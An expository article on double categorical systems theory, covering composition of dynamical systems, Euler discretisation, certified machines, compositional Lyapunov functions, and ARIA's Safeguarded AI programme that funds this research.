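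Libkind and Myers restrict the interactions using the general observation that the wiring diagrams of a doctrine are its free interactions. In algebra, a free structure contains only what its starting pieces and the rules require. For port-plugging, the starting piece is one object, a point, and the rules require closure under disjoint union and gluing. Disjoint unions of points give the finite sets, and gluing these together gives finite sets again. The free category with finite colimits on one object is therefore the category of finite sets, and its cospans are the undirected wiring diagrams. Starting with several objects instead gives several types of port, such as electrical and hydraulic, and only ports of the same type can meet at a junction.

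Variable sharing leads to the same diagrams. The free category with finite limits on one object is the category of finite sets with its arrows reversed, so a span in it is again a cospan of finite sets. This is why one undirected diagram can describe both merging nodes and equating variables.

For Moore machines whose available inputs don't depend on their outputs, the relevant free structure is a category with finite products, also called a cartesian category. The free cartesian category on one object X has the powers Xⁿ as its objects, and each arrow picks one of its inputs for each of its outputs. For example, one arrow from X² to X³ sends (a, b) to (b, b, a). Like wires, these arrows can only copy, drop or reorder values. A lens in this category is a directed wiring diagram, which connects each outer output to an inner output, and each inner input to either an inner output or an outer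 input.

A modeller can add multiplication to the starting pieces to allow products, which the corrected mod-4 counter from the first section needs. This gives wiring diagrams with multiplication boxes. Adding a single operation from X to X gives diagrams with delays.

To make free diagrams act on systems, Libkind and Myers use a marking, which sends each type of port to an object of the original category. For Petri nets there is one type, and the marking sends it to the net with one species and no transitions. An interface with three ports then stands for three species, so diagrams can glue nets only along species, though the nets themselves are as general as before. A different marking could send the type to the net with one transition from one species to another, and each port would then expose a transition together with its two species. For differential equations, marking the real line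 gives the directed composition that Vagner, Spivak and Lerman studied in 2014.

### Compositionality from a map of data

In Euler's method with steps of length h, a state x that changes at rate v is followed by the state x + hv. This formula turns a tangent vector into a next state, so it relates the tangency for differential equations to the one for discrete machines. Libkind and Myers cite it as an example of a map between tangencies.

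One component follows dx/dt = −x, and another follows dy/dt = a − y, where a is an input. Connecting x to a gives the coupled equations dx/dt = −x and dy/dt = x − y. We start at x = 1 and y = 0, and take h = 0.1.

If we discretise first, the components become:

x → x + 0.1(−x)

y → y + 0.1(a − y)

Setting a = x = 1 gives the new state (0.9, 0.1). If we couple first, the initial rates are −1 for x and 1 for y, so Euler's method again gives (0.9, 0.1).

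The agreement holds for every directed wiring diagram. A generalized Moore machine is a lens from its states to its interface. Euler's method composes another lens onto the state side, and wiring composes one onto the interface side. Composition of lenses is associative, so applying the two in either order gives the same result.

Exact solutions don't combine in this way if you solve each component with its input held constant. With a fixed at 1, the second equation gives y = 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 0.0952, after 0.1 units of time. The coupled equations give y = 0.1e^(−0.1), or about 0.0905, because x falls during the step. Euler's value of 0.1 is less accurate than either. Compositionality guarantees that the two orders of work give the same answer, but that answer may be inaccurate.

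More accurate numerical methods can fail in the same way. The midpoint method, which uses the rate of change halfway through the step, gives y = 0.095 if we treat the second component alone with a = 1, but 0.09 if we couple the components first. Libkind and colleagues note that many standard numerical methods do not respect composition. Libkind and Myers nevertheless expect that the Runge–Kutta methods, a family that includes the midpoint method, could also come from a map between tangencies. Such a map may change the state spaces, so the components might also exchange their intermediate values.

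Euler's method also fails to preserve some system maps. The function x → x² is a map from the system dx/dt = x to the system dy/dt = 2y. Starting from x = y = 1, a step of 0.1 takes x to 1.1 and y to 1.2, but 1.1² is 1.21. To get a map between whole modules, one has to keep only the maps that take straight steps to straight steps, such as linear maps.

Other maps of data give different theorems. One map replaces a probability distribution with its support, which is roughly the set of possible outcomes. Libkind and Myers use a version of this map to relate Markov decision processes to nondeterministic machines. We can then work out what is possible in a composite from what is possible in its parts, without calculating probabilities.

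### Trajectories with chance in them

The doctrine of generalized Moore machines produces modules for nondeterministic and random systems, but under the ordinary definition of a system map, some of these systems have no trajectories. A trajectory is a map from a clock to the system. It sends each time to a single state and must agree with the system's update. If a machine tosses a fair coin at every step, its update gives a distribution, half heads and half tails, and no single next state agrees with that.

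Sending each time to a distribution over states instead would lose information about how states at different times are related. For example, the coin-tosser and a machine that tosses a coin once and then alternates between heads and tails both show heads with probability 1/2 at every time. But the first two results differ with probability 1/2 for the coin-tosser and probability 1 for the alternating machine. Wang (2025), in *Nondeterministic Behaviours in Double Categorical Systems Theory*, published that February, noted that the notions of trajectory in Myers's earlier framework had problems. According to Wang, a satisfactory notion must include joint distributions, which give the probabilities of whole sequences of states.

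Wang proposed instead keeping the update deterministic and giving it an extra input that represents a named source of randomness, such as the result of the coin toss. A trajectory then consists of a joint distribution for times 0 to n, for every n. The construction uses a Markov category with conditionals, an abstract version of probability theory in which conditional probabilities always exist.

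To combine a trajectory of a component with the behaviour of its surroundings, Wang assumes that the two are independent once the values at the interface are known. Let x stand for the component's states and randomness, y for the values at the interface, and z for the outside inputs and the randomness in the wiring. For ordinary probabilities the rule is:

P(x, y, z) = P(x, y) × P(z | y)

The squares of the double category now contain these joint distributions. In the deterministic theory, a square only recorded that certain equations held.

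The construction is incomplete because the distributions for different lengths of time may disagree. If we take the composite's distribution for times 0 to 5 and ignore time 5, we should get its distribution for times 0 to 4, but this can fail even when the distributions we started from are consistent. Wang notes simple counterexamples, including cases where the interface carries information at some times but not others, and leaves finding a suitable extra condition to future work. Wang's construction also covers only directed composition and does not allow updates that are random without a named source.

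Myers commented on earlier versions of Wang's paper, but Libkind and Myers did not adopt the proposal in the double operadic theory. Their 2025 paper does not cite Wang, and its maps between random machines do not contain joint distributions.

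## Mid-2025 to the end of 2026: composing safety proofs, and the Safeguarded AI programme

A system map can be evidence that a system is safe or stable. In 2025 Libkind and Myers planned to build "certified systems theories" from such maps, so that proofs about components would combine into a proof about the composite system. Capucci and Myers carried out part of this plan in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (2026).

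The method they adapt, assume-guarantee reasoning, goes back to Amir Pnueli's work in the 1980s. Checking a large system directly is hard because the joint states multiply. Ten components with ten states each have ten billion joint states. Engineers would rather check the components one at a time, but few components are safe in every environment. So each component comes with an assumption about its inputs and a guarantee about its outputs.

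### Certified machines

Take a Moore machine with update u and readout r. Let φ pick out its safe states, α the inputs that meet the assumption and γ the outputs that meet the guarantee. Capucci and Myers call the machine certified when two implications hold for every state s and input i:

φ(s) and α(i) imply φ(u(s, i))

φ(s) implies γ(r(s))

A certified machine that starts in a safe state stays safe for as long as its inputs meet the assumption. Here are two machines that output their own states.

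| | First machine | Second machine |
|---|---|---|
| Update | s → s/2 + i | t → t/2 + m |
| Safe states | −2 to 2 | −4 to 4 |
| Assumption on inputs | −1 to 1 | −2 to 2 |
| Guarantee on outputs | −2 to 2 | −4 to 4 |

Both are certified. In the first, s/2 and i are each at most 1 in size, so the next state is at most 2 in size. In the second, both terms are at most 2 in size, so the next state is at most 4.

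The first proof rule is that connecting certified machines by a certified wiring diagram gives a certified machine. A diagram is certified if the components' guarantees imply the composite's guarantee and, together with the assumption on the outside inputs, imply every component's assumption. Suppose we feed s into m. The machine s guarantees outputs between −2 and 2, which is exactly what m assumes. The composite therefore keeps both states safe if the outside input stays between −1 and 1, and we don't have to check the two update rules again.

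Feeding s back into i fails the test, because a value between −2 and 2 need not lie between −1 and 1. The resulting system is indeed unsafe, because its update is s → 1.5s, which takes the safe state 2 to the unsafe state 3.

Other feedback loops pass. If the second machine outputs t/4 instead of t, it can guarantee outputs between −1 and 1, so we can feed s into m and t/4 into i. Each machine's assumption now depends on the other's guarantee. The argument avoids circularity because a Moore machine's output depends only on its current state. If the current states are safe, the current outputs are acceptable, and these outputs make the next states safe.

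The test can also reject a loop that is safe. If the first machine's update were s → s/2 − i, feeding s into i would give s → −s/2, which never leaves the safe range, but the ranges at the interface still don't match. Capucci and Myers allow an assumption to depend on the current output, which lets the test accept this loop. We can assume that s/2 − i lies between −2 and 2, which is true when i = s. But this assumption repeats the update rule, so checking the diagram is no easier than checking the composite directly.

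The second rule transfers a certificate back along a system map. For example, a detailed machine might have two state variables, which update by p → p/2 + a and q → q/2 + b, and output p + q. A map from it to the first machine in the table sends the state (p, q) to p + q and the input (a, b) to a + b. The transferred certificate is that p + q stays between −2 and 2 if a + b stays between −1 and 1. It doesn't limit p alone, which could be 100 while q is −100. When the map is a trajectory, the same rule implies that if the state is safe and the input is acceptable at time n, the state is safe at time n + 1.

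Computer scientists had already studied assume-guarantee reasoning for Moore machines. Capucci and Myers add a single construction that gives both rules for many kinds of machine. A certified machine is a Moore machine built from sets that carry a predicate instead of plain sets, and a certified diagram is a lens built from the same kind of sets. To extend this to another kind of machine, one adds predicates to its tangency, including a rule for when a change counts as safe. For example, a set of next states for a nondeterministic machine can count as safe when all its members are safe.

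### Stability of differential equations

For differential equations, the usual certificate is a Lyapunov function, which is zero at an equilibrium and positive elsewhere. If it decreases along every trajectory, the system returns to equilibrium, and one can check this without solving the equation. Systems with inputs need a weaker property, which Eduardo Sontag introduced in 1989 under the name input-to-state stability. Roughly, small inputs push the state only a small distance from equilibrium, and the effect of the starting state dies away. A function φ certifies this if

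rate of change of φ ≤ α(a) − κ(φ)

where a is the input, α(a) measures its size, and κ is zero at zero and increases without limit.

For example, the system dx/dt = −x + a satisfies the condition with φ = x², α(a) = a² and κ(φ) = φ, because the rate of change of x² is −2x² + 2ax, which is at most a² − x². The system dy/dt = −y + m satisfies it in the same way, with the function y².

Suppose we now feed x into m and try x² + y² for the composite. Adding the two bounds gives a² − x² + x² − y², or a² − y². The x² terms cancel, so the bound no longer shows that x settles down. If we use y²/2 for the second system instead, the sum is a² − x²/2 − y²/2 and the condition holds, so the composite is stable even though the first pair of functions didn't prove it.

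Capucci and Myers handle this by attaching a "slack" to each connection, which records how much of the components' decay the connection uses up. Slacks add when connections compose, and the composite is stable only if some decay is left over. (In their own example of two systems in series, the printed condition on the slack has α₁ where the argument needs α₂, the assumption of the system that receives the signal.)

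The result is again a module of systems, but unlike the first case, it does not come from the general construction. Capucci and Myers had to construct it directly, partly because composing lenses leaves no place for slack.

Both rules require suitable predicates or functions for the components, and finding these is often the hard part. The paper covers only the algebra and leaves "practical implementations" for real model checking to future work. Another goal is to go beyond safe states to properties of whole histories, such as that every request eventually gets an answer.

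### Modules, double operads and clocks

The theory takes its name from double operads but works with modules. In the short definition given by Topos Institute's *DOTS from double theories* (2025), an algebra of a double operad has a category of systems, a category of interfaces and a category of interactions, and each interaction takes an unordered collection of interfaces and returns one. The diagram for the SIR model would then act on the infection and recovery nets directly, without first forming their parallel product.

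For ordinary categories the choice hardly matters, because a symmetric monoidal category is the same thing as an operad in which a single combined type can stand for any list of types. Libkind and Myers conjecture a similar equivalence between their modules and the algebras of double operads that have all such combined types, subject to technical conditions on the maps. They left the proof to later work and warned that the two notions differ more in the double setting. Their constructions give algebras of double operads even without the conjecture, so the name is accurate.

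The difference may matter in practice. In *On composing morphisms of directed wiring diagrams*, Chaudhuri (March 2026) asked other category theorists whether the theory composes maps as well as systems. The philosopher David Corfield replied that it does, and added that modules work well when there is one global notion of time, while algebras of double operads work well when time is distributed. Corfield (2026) credits this remark to Myers in his April slides, *Philosophical Applied Category Theory*.

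Myers's reason concerns clocks. If two components share a clock, a trajectory of each gives a trajectory of the pair, because both components move at every tick. If each has its own clock, the two trajectories don't determine which tick comes first. One has to specify a combined clock, for example one in which either side may tick alone or both may tick together. With double operads, according to Myers, one supplies these ways of combining clocks as well as the clocks themselves. The remark is informal, but if it is right, modules may be poorly suited to distributed software, where the parts have no common clock.

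In July 2026, Lambert and colleagues proposed a different approach to the foundations, which starts from the interfaces instead of one large labelled double category. A twisted double functor assigns to each interface the category of systems that have it, and to each interaction a functor that turns systems with the inner interface into systems with the outer one. To each interface map it assigns a profunctor, which gives the system maps between any two systems along that interface map. The assignment swaps the two directions, sending interactions, which are loose arrows, to functors, which are tight, and interface maps, which are tight, to profunctors, which are loose. They also construct a way to turn labelled double categories into this form and a way to go back, and conjecture that each undoes the other.

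### Predicates as systems

Capucci and Myers attach predicates to machines. In another line of work, the predicates are themselves the systems, as x < y and y < z are in variable sharing. Joining systems combines their predicates with "and", and hiding a port puts "there exists" in front of its variable. Joining these two predicates and hiding y gives "there is a y with x < y and y < z", which for whole numbers means that z is at least x + 2.

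Category theorists describe a logic of this kind with a regular hyperdoctrine, which assigns to each list of variables the predicates in those variables, ordered by implication. It also has operations for substitution and for "there exists", which must obey two laws. The first makes substitution compatible with "there exists". The second, the Frobenius law, lets a condition that doesn't mention y move outside "there is a y". For example, "there is a y with x > 0 and x < y" means the same as "x > 0, and there is a y with x < y".

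Earlier work had expressed the first law through spans. Siqueira (2025), in *Double-functorial representation of regular hyperdoctrines*, did the same for the Frobenius law and proved that regular hyperdoctrines correspond to certain double functors out of a double category of spans. Siqueira applied this to specifications of port-plugging systems, so that the specifications can be composed using diagrams, much as the systems are.

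In *Hyperdoctrines in DOTS*, a seminar talk at the Topos Institute in August, Nachmany (2026) built a systems theory out of regular logic. In one of Nachmany's examples, an automaton has an input z, and regular logic can express that z leaves some state unchanged, because this statement needs only "there exists" and "equals". Regular logic has no "not", so it cannot directly express that z changes every state. Nachmany's next steps include stronger logics and a set of worked certificates for Moore machines, with proofs that each certificate holds exactly when the machine has the property it certifies.

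### ARIA's case for a common framework

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funded the 2025 paper of Libkind and Myers and all of this work on certificates and hyperdoctrines, except possibly Nachmany's talk. The money comes from Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme to develop mathematical tools that AI agents can use to model critical systems and prove things about them.

In *Safeguarded AI*, a thesis dated May 2026, the programme's director, Nora Ammann, argues for a common substrate in which people can express, combine and refine specialised modelling languages. The argument rests on the fact that real systems are mixed. A power grid, for example, combines software that switches, currents that vary continuously, demand that is partly random and perhaps a neural network as controller. Modelling languages exist for each of these, but "hard-coding any single one would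 prematurely cap the scope of potential applications". The thesis compares the substrate to the relational model of 1970, on which the database language SQL was built. The programme is betting on category theory because Petri nets, circuits and automata are all diagrams of objects related by rules.

This is a good argument for having some common framework, but not for DOTS in particular. The thesis's section on theory does not mention DOTS, though the reading list includes the paper by Capucci and Myers. Sharing a definition is also not enough to combine languages. An interaction in a module connects systems of one kind, so to join an automaton to a differential equation, one must first bring both into the same module, for instance by replacing the equation with discrete steps.

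The link to certificates is closer. Ammann expects AI to do the hard search for a certificate, which a small trusted program then checks. Ammann gives Lyapunov functions as the standard example of a certificate. Rules for composition would let the AI search for a certificate for each component, which is a smaller task than finding one for the whole system. Any such proof is about a model, and Ammann notes that trust then depends on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to examine carefully.

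### The programme's change of course

In *Category-theoretic systems theory*, slides from February 2025, Corfield had already placed DOTS "at the centre of our approach" to guarantees for cyber-physical systems. According to the project list on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, Myers leads "Double Categorical Systems Theory for Safeguarded AI" at Topos Research UK, and Capucci leads a project on specification languages. Libkind is not listed there as a project leader.

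Myers was originally going to integrate the formalisms of many separate teams, which Baez thought "would be a huge job". In November 2025 Baez reported in *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)*, on the blog Azimuth, that the plan had narrowed to three parts: a "categorical core" for programming with category theory, DOTS, and example applications such as coloured Petri nets. All but a few teams had been cut off from the main project and could do what they liked. Baez had chosen not to be involved, and apologised in advance for errors. ARIA's list, as of August 2026, is compatible with this account, since it marks 15 of the 22 theory projects as active but does not show which belong to the main project.

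The programme's aims changed at about the same time. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the director, explained that frontier AI had improved faster than expected, so paying a team to develop specialised AI for the programme no longer seemed worthwhile. ARIA dropped that part and extended the toolkit from controlling physical systems to verifying software and hardware as well. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall. Ammann's thesis confirms that £18 million moved from machine learning to tools. According to the thesis, the programme no longer hopes for early international agreement that powerful AI should run only behind verified "gatekeepers", and aims instead to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

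This shift helps DOTS by directing more money to tools, but Ammann's list of targets includes concurrent and distributed software. Myers's remark about clocks suggests that modules are the half of the theory less suited to such software.

### The exposition and the software

Baez also reported that Myers, Libkind, Capucci, Jason Brown and others were to write a 300-page "thesis" on the whole setup by September 2026. ARIA likewise says its theory teams are meant to produce a single definition of dissertation length. It is unclear whether this document has appeared.

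The nearest thing to an implementation is CatColab, the Topos Institute's software for building scientific models together. *ACT for modeling*, an undated text on applied category theory, reports that ideas from DOTS "are being implemented in CatColab". CatColab is built on double theories, which are double categories that each describe a kind of model. The Topos Institute's post shows that any double theory gives a theory of systems that compose by gluing, so CatColab and DOTS fit together mathematically, at least for port-plugging. But in the March 2026 discussion, Baez still listed as an open question how compatible CatColab would be with DOTS in actual software. The notebook that Ink & Switch host for Safeguarded AI introduces coloured Petri nets and alifib, an experimental language whose programs are diagrams, and the notebook's index does not mention DOTS.

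In their papers, Libkind and Myers write about witnessing safety and liveness properties of systems in general and do not claim to make AI safe. Replying to a forum user called Moby-Dick (2026), Baez wrote that the programme as a whole is "not exactly about 'AI alignment'" but about telling an AI exactly what to do and checking that it does it. A commenter in *Safeguarded AI Meeting* (2025), an online discussion, thought that much of the programme combined existing things, including the Courser–Baez approach to composition in a "newfangled" double operadic form, and that doing them all at once was new. The commenter acknowledged that people could misuse the technology but expected it to do more good than harm.
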